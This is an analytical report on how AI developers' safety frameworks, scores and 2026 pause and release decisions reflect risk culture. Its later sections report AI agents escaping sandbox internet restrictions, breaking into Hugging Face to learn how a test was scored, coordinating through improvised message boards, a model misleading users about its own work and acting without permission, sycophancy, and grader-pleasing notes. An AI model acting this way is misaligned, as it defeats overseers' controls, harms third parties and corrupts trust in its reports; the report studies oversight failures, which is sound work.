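Job titles, committees and reporting procedures survived almost every revision at both Anthropic and OpenAI, as did safeguards that staff had already built. For example, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which include automated filters for dangerous biological questions, rewards for outsiders who find ways round them and controls on who gets exemptions. The companies were much more likely to remove exact numbers and promises about future models.

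Path dependence explains this pattern well. Engineers have organised their work around the filters, and the Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, so dropping a safeguard would disrupt much other work. But no engineers, customers or software depend on a promise about a model that does not exist yet.

Cost explains the pattern just as well. Anthropic said it had introduced the ASL-3 safeguards at reasonable cost, but that the protections it had planned for later levels might have been impossible. A company under competitive pressure would keep cheap safeguards and drop expensive ones even without path dependence. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would need a safeguard that is expensive to run and deeply built into a company's systems. If path dependence is strong, the company should keep that safeguard even after a new competitor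 would no longer choose to adopt it.

Selznick's theory has less support. If Anthropic's staff had come to value the pause pledge for its own sake, leaders would have struggled to remove it. They removed it after 29 months, but kept the name Responsible Scaling Policy, the officer role and the practice of publishing a changelog. Staff may have become attached to the policy as a symbol of being careful, more than to any particular clause. This is a guess, because nobody has published a survey of how staff reacted.

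Anthropic now relies partly on public goals that it does not treat as binding. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets target dates, and the company says it will try not to lower a goal just because it has missed it. One goal was to develop an internal method of finding weaknesses in its biological filters that would match the combined efforts of all the outsiders in its reward programme. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that Anthropic met this goal with an automated system in October 2026, almost three months early. This is some evidence that a non-binding goal can get work done, though Anthropic chose the goal and judged its own success. It had also thought beforehand that it would probably succeed, so the example reveals little about what happens when a goal conflicts with a launch.

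### Whether companies copy one another

Anthropic hoped from the start that other developers would imitate its policy, and it notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months and that some companies later built filters like its own. Amodei describes one way this happens. When recruits choose Anthropic over a rival because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the rival so, and he says that rivals then become much more interested in the practice. This fits DiMaggio and Powell's account of how professions spread norms through the job market. However, the evidence is Amodei's own recollection, he benefits from the story as Anthropic's chief executive, and he gives no examples that outsiders can check.

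METR's comparison allows a rough test. METR looked for nine elements in the twelve frameworks and found 89 of a possible 108, or 82%. All twelve companies described safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a way to update the policy. Eleven covered the security of model weights, the files a thief would need to run the model.

Fewer frameworks included clauses that could halt a company's work or reveal bad news. Nine set conditions for halting a release, eight set conditions for halting development, and seven committed the company to testing a model's full abilities. This is roughly what decoupling predicts, since companies can easily copy the visible parts of a framework and leave out the parts that would constrain them. Some omissions have a more innocent explanation, because a company that builds less powerful models has less need for a rule about when to stop developing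 them.

The 82% overstates how much copying took place. METR was looking for common elements, so its list is weighted towards what the frameworks share. It also counted an element as present however weakly a company had worded it. The companies had all made the same promises in Seoul, and METR had described what such a policy might contain, so their frameworks could be similar without one company copying another.

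Differences between the frameworks show that the companies made some of their own choices about which dangers mattered. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, but Google DeepMind's third framework, published that September, covers harmful manipulation. Cohere, which sells models to businesses, concentrates on more immediate harms such as discriminatory outputs and insecure code.

The companies have been more alike in allowing themselves to take rivals into account. Stelling and colleagues found such clauses at Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, as well as OpenAI. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if rivals lacked equivalent ones, because the extra risk it added would then be small. Meta's threshold applied only to a model that would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible. Google DeepMind had no such clause in its second framework and added one to its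 third, five months after OpenAI did. Google DeepMind may have imitated OpenAI, or the two may have responded separately to the same competitors. Either way, if one company's standards fall, the written policies of several others can now allow them to lower theirs.

### What a high score measures

Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the same twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from the risk management approach of Campos and colleagues. One of two researchers first scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, giving vague promises lower scores than firm ones, and two more researchers checked the results for consistency.

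Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. Any company could raise its score to 54% by copying the best existing clause on every criterion. No company scored 25% or more for defining its risk tolerance in terms an outsider could verify.

The companies scored especially low on risk culture. On the main criterion, whether awareness of risk is part of daily work, eight of the twelve scored 10% or lower. NVIDIA scored highest, at 75%. Its framework describes regular safety drills, interviews with engineers to find early warning signs, and efforts to make risk awareness part of the ordinary work of researchers and product managers. Anthropic and xAI each scored 50%, Anthropic mainly for compulsory training in information security and xAI for saying it might survey employees about future developments.

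Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 scored 90% on a separate criterion, whether staff can speak up. OpenAI scored 25% because it had a whistleblower policy but did not promise in its framework to protect whistleblowers from retaliation.

These scores measure what companies have written, which can be far from what they do. xAI received 75% for its promises to whistleblowers but released Grok 4 without the model report that its framework had promised. A company with good habits may also score too low because it has never described them. NVIDIA's score would be the same whether its safety drills were frequent and demanding or existed mostly on paper.

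Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this limit and give another reason for caution. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top scorer was a company outside the five they regarded as leading the field. Smaller developers may have better ideas, but they may also find strict promises easier to publish because they don't expect to have to keep them soon. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third overall with 24%. The researchers disclosed this and published their reasons for every score, so readers can check for favouritism.

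Company rankings change when raters look beyond the text of the safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues, who rated the text, gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, takes a similarly broad view in its AI Safety Index. The December 2025 edition graded eight companies, including three from China: Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top grade of C+, and no Chinese company scored above a D. SaferAI, by contrast, scored only companies that had published frameworks. Z.ai had promised one in Seoul but had not produced it, and Alibaba and DeepSeek had made no such promise. Ratings based only on frameworks therefore leave out some of the competitors whose behaviour American companies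 cite as a reason to relax their own rules.

### What the law makes harder to change

Voluntary frameworks have become the model for legislation. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework that explains how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, which would make unexplained revisions like xAI's harder to repeat.

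California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, including breaking its own framework. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in 2026, about a million times that amount, so the fine alone would not deter a company in a close race. An official finding that the company had broken its own safety rules could do more damage, particularly if it was trying to attract customers or sell shares.

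California's law lets each developer choose how strict its framework is. A developer that promises 30 days of testing and does 25 may have broken the law, while one that promises "appropriate" testing and does five days probably hasn't. Stricter enforcement of written promises therefore gives developers' lawyers more reason to make them vague. Public comparisons such as SaferAI's discourage this by giving vague promises lower scores.

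Companies can also keep their legal duties and voluntary commitments in separate documents. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to cover the requirements of particular laws. Two months later it dropped its pledge from the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it calls voluntary. OpenAI likewise has a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its Preparedness Framework. Separate documents make sense if the law defines catastrophe differently from the company. They also let a company revise its more ambitious promises without changing its legal document, so the law may entrench the existence of a framework but not its strongest clauses.

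New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties to publish and follow a framework from 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Fines can reach $3 million for repeated violations. A second state with similar requirements strengthens path dependence, because it makes it more expensive for a developer to abandon the teams and records it built to meet the first state's law.

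The European Union specifies in more detail what a framework must contain. Developers can show that they comply with its AI Act by signing a code of practice, which most of the large American companies have done, though Meta refused. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. In March 2025, Anthropic had dropped a related commitment to define tests for the next safety level in advance. The code restores part of that commitment, and Anthropic can't remove it by revising its own policy.

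The code also addresses culture directly. Measure 8.3 asks signatories to promote a "healthy risk culture" and lists examples of how to recognise one:

- Leaders communicate the framework clearly to staff.
- Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about risk.
- The people who assess risk have enough independence, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking.
- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so and understand the framework.
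- Staff use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on what they report.
- The company reminds staff every year of its policy on protecting whistleblowers.
- It does not retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about serious risks.

A company could satisfy the first and sixth of these with a few emails. The surveys and the use of reporting channels are much better evidence because they depend on what staff believe and do. They could reveal the decoupling that SaferAI's method cannot detect. If 90% of staff know how to report a concern but only 40% feel comfortable doing so, the culture does not support the policy.

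Even these measures need careful interpretation, because a rise in reports can be a good sign, as Edmondson's hospital study suggests. The code also offers its indicators only as examples, so a company can emphasise the ones that are easiest to meet. The possible penalties, however, are larger than California's. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover for breaches of the Act, though not simply for a poor survey result. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million.

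Entrenching today's methods also has a downside. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) argues that developers' emerging practices often fit poorly with established risk management and may even undermine it. It also finds little stable scientific agreement on many questions. If legislators copy these practices too closely, companies may spend years perfecting tests that measure the wrong thing. California largely avoids this danger by letting companies choose their methods, but this also lets them choose weak ones.

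Amodei now wants legislation to cover risk assessment, audits, embedded assessors and limits on the speed of AI development. This fits Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge, since a law could make rivals stop at the same time. Such a law would also protect Anthropic from competitors willing to take more risk, so the proposal serves its commercial interest as well as its stated principles. Legislators can judge the proposal as they would any company's framework, by asking whether it would require the company behind it to do something costly that it could otherwise avoid.

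## Decisions to release, delay or pause

Release decisions are most informative about a company's risk tolerance when somebody has raised a warning and the company still has a reason to go ahead. If every test is reassuring, careful and careless companies alike will release the model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described in unusual detail its decision to release a ChatGPT update that made the underlying model, GPT-4o, sycophantic (overly flattering or agreeable). The update reached users on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model confirmed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put the number of people using ChatGPT each week at the time at about 500 million.

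The fault arose in reinforcement learning, in which a model's answers are scored and the model becomes more likely to write the kind that score well. OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

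Before the release, OpenAI had several kinds of evidence, and its routine treated them very differently:

| Evidence | What it showed | Its part in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests | Mostly whether a malicious user could do harm, with no test for sycophancy | Could block a launch |
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good results | Counted in favour |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the update | Decided the matter |
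| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off | Considered and outweighed |
| Research on users' emotional reliance | Not yet part of the release process | None |

The expert testers were experienced model designers. None of them had formally flagged sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time, and some testers were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI released the model because of the favourable numbers, despite the testers' concerns.

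The user trial was a weaker check than it seemed because it measured success partly by thumbs-up ratings, which were also used in training. A model that had learned to win approval by flattering people would do well in both training and the trial. The only evidence against the update was the testers' unease, which didn't depend on users' approval.

NASA's managers discounted the same kind of unease before the Challenger launch. Vague unease can be informative. Suppose one update in ten has a serious flaw, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of flawed updates and 30% of sound ones. In 100 updates, they would feel uneasy about 8 of the 10 flawed ones and 27 of the 90 sound ones. An update that made them uneasy would have a 23% chance (8 in 35) of being flawed, more than twice the usual rate. That would easily justify another week of testing, though perhaps not cancelling the update.

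OpenAI judged that it had made the wrong call after it knew how the update had turned out. In its account, OpenAI does not say how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well, so readers cannot tell how well the testers' unease predicted problems. If testers objected to nearly every update, ignoring them was more reasonable than it now looks.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) criticised the company's first explanation as thin but compared the second to a good engineering report on a service failure.

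In that second account, OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative and user trials looked good. It also said it would:

- add tests for sycophancy to the release process
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- sometimes let volunteers try an update early
- announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

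The promise about qualitative evidence matters most because it makes testers' impressions a formal part of the decision. Another automated test, this time for sycophancy, would catch that fault but miss the next one that nobody had thought to measure.

The company's routine explains this release better than competition does. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, so a week's delay would probably have done the company little harm. OpenAI mentioned no rival or deadline in its account, though a company might leave these out. Commercial interest probably influenced the company earlier, when staff came to treat users' approval as a good measure of quality.

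### Meta's content rules and Grok 4

In August 2025, Reuters revealed an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out which chatbot answers staff should treat as acceptable. The rules allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, removed the passages after Reuters asked about them, and called them erroneous and inconsistent with its policies.

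The reviewers had the example answers in front of them, so a missing test cannot explain this case. They may have found the answers acceptable, or each may have assumed that someone else had read the passage closely. Reuters did not establish whether any reviewer had objected. The document is still rare evidence of what a company had approved in writing, and the company changed it in response to a journalist's objection.

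xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a system card. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised this publicly. They worked for xAI's rivals, but anyone could check that the card was missing. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. About six weeks after the launch, xAI published a model card with results on dangerous knowledge, dishonesty and the refusal of harmful requests. The card does not settle whether Hendrycks was right, since xAI could have run some of those tests after the release. It does suggest that xAI was willing to launch before outsiders could examine its evidence.

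### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI interrupted work on its own models at least three times in 2026. The first and smallest interruption involved a model trained to work on long tasks. The company paused staff access after users on its staff saw failures that the model's tests had not covered, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). It turned the failures into new tests, improved the training, added monitoring and then restored limited access. OpenAI cited the episode as support for iterative deployment, and it is a good example of the practice because a few employees encountered the problem before any customer did.

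OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the August pause to the Hugging Face incident and to the company's own tests, which indicated that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then reviewed each project before letting it resume. The two-week pause applied to reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. As of 18 August, a significant number of projects were still waiting to move to more secure systems.

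The argument against stopping was the delay to research, which OpenAI called a "great cost" without giving a figure. It did estimate that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If computing power is what limits that work, the same amount now supports only about 83% as much of it (1 ÷ 1.2). Over a year, this is equivalent to losing two months of work, more than would be lost in a two-week pause. The monitoring is therefore better evidence of a change in risk tolerance than the pause, provided that OpenAI keeps it running.

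OpenAI also introduced a rule for pausing activity when monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The monitors alert the safety, security and research teams, which are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

On 20 September, an agent in training bypassed its internet restrictions. The run was expected to stop automatically but didn't, and staff were confused about whether it should have. Someone stopped it manually about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). If the August rule covered this alert, staff took about five times as long as it allowed. That would be decoupling, though confusion about a new procedure is less worrying than a decision to ignore it.

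OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and abandoned the training of the model involved. It said it would resume the paused work once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had made further attempts to break into its own systems. Exame's *OpenAI pausa treinamento de modelo avançado após 'fuga' de agentes* (2026) reports that Sydney von Arx, founder of the AI safety organisation Nightingale, asked whether the company would find the root cause or apply a superficial fix and resume as soon as it could.

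OpenAI used AI agents to attack its training systems, and they found weaknesses in almost every service that still had a connection to the outside. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company then decided to train its most advanced models without any internet access until it had adequate safeguards. Removing access makes escape harder but doesn't explain why a model tried to escape. OpenAI said its training had already penalised the behaviour correctly, so the root cause von Arx asked about may still be there.

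OpenAI's pause in frontier model training lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had already stated its conditions for resuming, so outsiders could compare them with what it did. OpenAI itself decided when it had met them, and it announced the resumption about three weeks after it happened.

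### Two versions of Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages from 3 September. Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that some cybersecurity customers received it first and other paying customers later, while users on the free and cheapest plans got no access. At first, OpenAI limited the most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers. It also warned that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work not directly related to security.

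Some of these limits are more informative than others. A company has an ordinary commercial reason to keep an expensive model from people who do not pay. It has less commercial reason to interrupt the legitimate work of paying customers, because doing so annoys them and mainly protects other people from attack.

InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report, says that OpenAI decided not to release its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model, due in October, wrote better than earlier ones and needed less help with long tasks, but in internal tests researchers found that it misled users about what it had done more often than its predecessor did. It also started tasks without permission and tried to use outside tools when this might be unsafe.

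Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, reports that the model failed its tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said more mildly that it did not quite meet the company's standard. If OpenAI had set a pass mark beforehand, the cancellation shows that it followed a rule. Otherwise, somebody looked at mixed results and chose caution, which would reveal more about the people involved.

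These were faults of honesty and reliability, which OpenAI had promised after the GPT-4o update to treat as grounds for blocking a launch. OpenAI released a minor update in April 2025 despite such a concern, but held back a flagship model over one in September 2026. This is fairly good evidence that its practice changed. But that summer's incidents had also made these faults look much more dangerous, so the promise may not explain the change.

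The cancellation delayed a new version by only 17 to 47 days, because OpenAI kept the underlying model for further training and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The delay still left OpenAI behind competitors on some measures. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had overtaken it on Artificial Analysis's general index, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). On the November edition of that index, Fable 5.2 scored 65, GPT-6.2 Astra 62 and the original Astra about 57, so the new version reduced OpenAI's gap to the leader from about eight points to three.

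GPT-6.2 Astra was also OpenAI's first public model rated High for its ability to speed up AI development, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI extended its monitoring and tightened its filters in response. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the release came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The timing is consistent with OpenAI hurrying to answer its rivals, but also with it having needed seven weeks to repair the model. Outsiders could better judge between these explanations if OpenAI published both versions' scores on the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed.

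### Anthropic's pauses and Meta's delay

In February 2026, before the summer's incidents, Anthropic staff noticed a model called Mythos Preview writing notes to a "reviewer", even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. They took this and other behaviour as signs that the model was learning to please whoever graded it, and discarded three days of training. In April, the company froze changes to its training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, for about a month. It was producing new environments faster than staff could check them. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company flagged more than 10% of them as faulty during the freeze and reinstated those only after repairs.

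From early April, Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. Gizmodo notes that around the same time the company said it would not release Mythos to the public because of the model's cybersecurity abilities. Withholding a finished model and stopping work on most new features costs potential revenue, so these decisions are stronger evidence of caution than three lost days of training.

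In July, Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own. It then paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused internal tests too. It also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. The company said it wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the barriers around its models (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). By 31 August, most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still awaiting review.

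Comparisons of AI developers based on public statements can exaggerate differences in their cultures. By mid-August, OpenAI had announced a pause, while Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not need one if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed in a post that it too had stopped some training for several weeks that summer, so the companies had behaved more alike than their earlier statements suggested.

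Anthropic also admitted that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed sound warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use for too long. In other cases there was no warning, and Anthropic later wrote that its tests before release had not revealed how badly its models could behave. Releasing a model after such tests is evidence that the company underestimated the risk, not that it was willing to accept more of it.

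Meta's delay is the hardest of these decisions to assess. On 15 September, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Meta had held back Muse, its personal AI agent, for several months to work on safety and security. ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026) reproduces his post. Zuckerberg did not say what the warning was, who raised it or when Meta had originally planned to launch Muse. Products are often late for ordinary reasons, and he had reason to present Meta as responsible because he was writing during a public argument about whether the industry should slow down.

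Zuckerberg argued that people will not want agents that ignore their instructions, and that developers face heavy liability if their models cause harm. On this view, self-interest is enough to make a company careful. The argument works well for a fault like GPT-6.1 Astra's, since a model that misreports its own work is a poor product, but it is weaker when the harm falls on strangers who cannot trace it to the company.

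### Culture, regulators or scandal

A pause may reflect a shared assumption among staff that work stops when safeguards fail. It may also reflect executives' fear of regulators, or a recent scandal that made continuing look worse than stopping.

Several of these decisions came before the July incidents became public, so scandal cannot explain all of them. They include Anthropic's discarded training, its April freeze and its refusal to release Mythos. OpenAI's pause of the long-running model probably belongs with them, since the company had built new tests and restored access by 20 July. Anthropic's account of the discarded training and the freeze is somewhat weaker evidence because it comes from a post the company published after the scandal, when it had good reason to list earlier acts of caution.

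The widest pauses in training, however, each followed an incident. OpenAI's pause in September had two possible motives, arising from incidents within days of each other. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links the pause to agents that had probed American government websites, but OpenAI's own report links it to the agent that got round its internet restrictions. The first explanation would make the pause look like a response to embarrassment, and the second would make it look more like a response to a fault the company had found itself.

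There is less evidence about regulators. A White House official said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). That suggests nobody ordered the delay, but companies also volunteer to avoid being ordered. OpenAI's framework also had a rule on Critical models, and California's fines gave the company a legal reason to follow it. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company follows its framework out of habit or on legal advice.

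The three explanations make different predictions about situations in which only one of the pressures changes:

| Explanation | Staff find a serious fault in a quiet month | A rival has a public scandal | A new law covers some developers but not others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | The company pauses | Its standards change little | Its standards change little |
| Fear of regulators | It pauses if it would have to report the fault | It becomes stricter if it expects new rules | Covered developers become stricter than the rest |
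| Recent scandal | It carries on | It becomes stricter, then relaxes as attention fades | Its standards change little |

To test these predictions, researchers would need a list of serious warnings at several developers, including those that executives overruled. Outsiders mostly learn about the pauses. As a result, a company that paused for five of 50 serious warnings in a year may look more careful than one that paused for both of the two it received.

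Researchers could use such a list to compare how developers responded to similar warnings in the same month, when all of them faced much the same laws and public attention. Suppose that in quiet months one developer stops work after six in ten warnings and another after two in ten, and that a delay would cost both about the same. Neither scandal nor regulation would explain the gap, so culture would be a strong candidate explanation. If both developers stopped work after one in ten warnings in quiet months and seven in ten after a scandal, culture would add little to the explanation.

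An easier way to test whether fear of scandal explains OpenAI's precautions is to see how long they last. The company has committed to training without internet access until its safeguards are adequate, and to monitoring that uses a fifth more computing power. If it drops these measures when public attention fades, without publishing new evidence that its models are safer, the scandal was probably what sustained them. Fear of scandal will be a much weaker explanation if OpenAI keeps them through a quiet year in which rivals train faster without them.

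## Investigations of the 2026 incidents and the access given to outsiders

Several of the pauses in 2026 followed incidents in which AI agents under test got into other organisations' computer systems. In the most serious incident, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July. On 26 August, OpenAI and METR each published a report on the attack. Both are mostly about the agents, but they also contain unusually good evidence of how people at OpenAI noticed and handled danger.

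### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI ran its cybersecurity tests in closed environments with no direct connection to the internet. Staff had switched off the filters that normally stop a model from carrying out attacks, to measure the most it could do. Safety therefore depended more on the barriers around the tests than it would for a product. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company had designed those barriers for the threat as it then understood it. After the attack, it concluded that removing the direct connection had not been enough.

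OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it used them mainly on its employees' coding work rather than on research and testing. The alerts that staff received came from general security software. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably too favourable, since the new system's designers knew by then what to look for.

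Staff still had several chances to notice that something was wrong:

| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | Security software flagged unusual activity, which responders traced to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
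| 5 July | After an internal service failed, responders found that agents had taken control of it | They took it offline and fixed known weaknesses, and the tests resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Security software flagged unusual activity again | Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

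Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed some of the signs and failed to act on others. The advice of 27 June is the most revealing, because responders had already linked the activity to agents passing messages to one another. OpenAI has not explained the advice. On-call staff may have judged the risk acceptable, or they may have thought the test was working as intended, since it was testing whether agents could attack things and an attack would not obviously look like a fault.

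They may also have been unsure whether it was up to them to stop a test. Since the attack, OpenAI has promised to define which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond and who may pause or end the activity. It also noted that agents' misbehaviour did not always fit its existing categories of safety incident and security incident. An event that fits neither category can easily have nobody in charge of it.

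Between 5 and 7 July, OpenAI found a specific cause, fixed it and carried on, much as NASA's engineers did after early damage to the shuttle's seals. It is harder to say whether OpenAI's staff had come to regard escaping agents as normal, as the normalisation of deviance would require. That depends on how many similar alerts they had let pass before June, which OpenAI's report does not state.

There is better evidence of the structural secrecy that Vaughan described at NASA, in which warnings can get lost without anyone concealing them. One team noticed the agents' messages in May, and responders came across them again in June. Yet in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that this channel existed or understand why it mattered.

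The test's creators had also warned that some of its tasks might be impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, because agents that could not succeed legitimately were more likely to look for another way. Removing the 198 tasks beforehand might have prevented much of the trouble, but staff could not have known which were impossible and which were merely too hard for current models.

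OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to connect it with its own agents, and by then Hugging Face had already discovered and announced the intrusion. Once OpenAI made the connection, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next. A company can evidently be open about its failures and still be poor at noticing them, so prompt disclosure is weak evidence that a safety culture works well in other respects.

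### What METR could examine

The independent report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. It describes six days' work at OpenAI over three visits. The three had planned only two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice. It gave them about 1,300 records of agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

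OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, nearly all about the agents, including how they reasoned and whether they had tried to hide their actions. They agreed to leave out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how the company had run its own investigation and whether its remedies would help. METR had earlier proposed a much broader kind of inquiry. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, such an inquiry would trace misbehaviour back to particular training runs and check whether the developer's remedies dealt with the causes. METR expected this to take weeks or months.

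The choice of dates limited the investigation as much as the choice of questions did. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the records that Wijk and colleagues reviewed came from 7 July or later. None of the five warnings in the table falls between 7 and 13 July, so readers have to rely on OpenAI's account of how its staff handled the warnings, which the investigators cannot confirm or contradict. The investigators also did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

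Wijk and colleagues' report differs from OpenAI's on some of the matters that both cover. OpenAI wrote that its agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, whereas Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI also called the attack an outlier caused by a rare combination of events, but several of its researchers told the investigators that the models involved had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May.

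These researchers may have learned of the tendency only after the attack, when OpenAI went back through its records. If some of them knew in May, the failure was less in detecting the tendency than in what happened to the information afterwards. Asking each of them when they first heard about it would help to establish which is true. The remark came up in interviews meant to be about the agents, which is a good reason to let investigators talk to staff even when the subject is technical.

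Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that they relied on AI agents to analyse the material, because they had far too much to read themselves, and that these agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but doubted they would have caught it if it had.

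They also depended on OpenAI's goodwill. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the basic terms of the work. Wijk and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they marked it. They acknowledged that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their findings, and there is no reason to doubt them, but investigators who rely on companies to invite them back have a reason to be lenient.

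A reader on the forum LessWrong wanted companies to give investigators the access and editorial independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, and suggested that a law might have to require it. Vaughan had the Challenger records, an example of what such powers can produce, and so had far more to work with than METR could get from nine conversations and the records OpenAI chose to share.

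### September's delay and Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's response to its incident of 20 September was a first test of its reforms. The reported delay of about two and a half hours was longer than the company's August rule allowed, but shorter than in July. On 19 July, responders took about five and a half hours from the alert to begin stopping the tests, and in the meantime agents gained wider control of OpenAI's own systems. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the July delay is measured from when the software raised the alert and the September delay from when a person acknowledged it.

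The earlier report may help explain September's confusion over whether the run should have stopped by itself. In August, OpenAI wrote that it was still building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answered an alert. Staff may have begun to rely on an automatic stop before it covered every kind of run, and a partial safeguard can increase risk if it makes people less careful.

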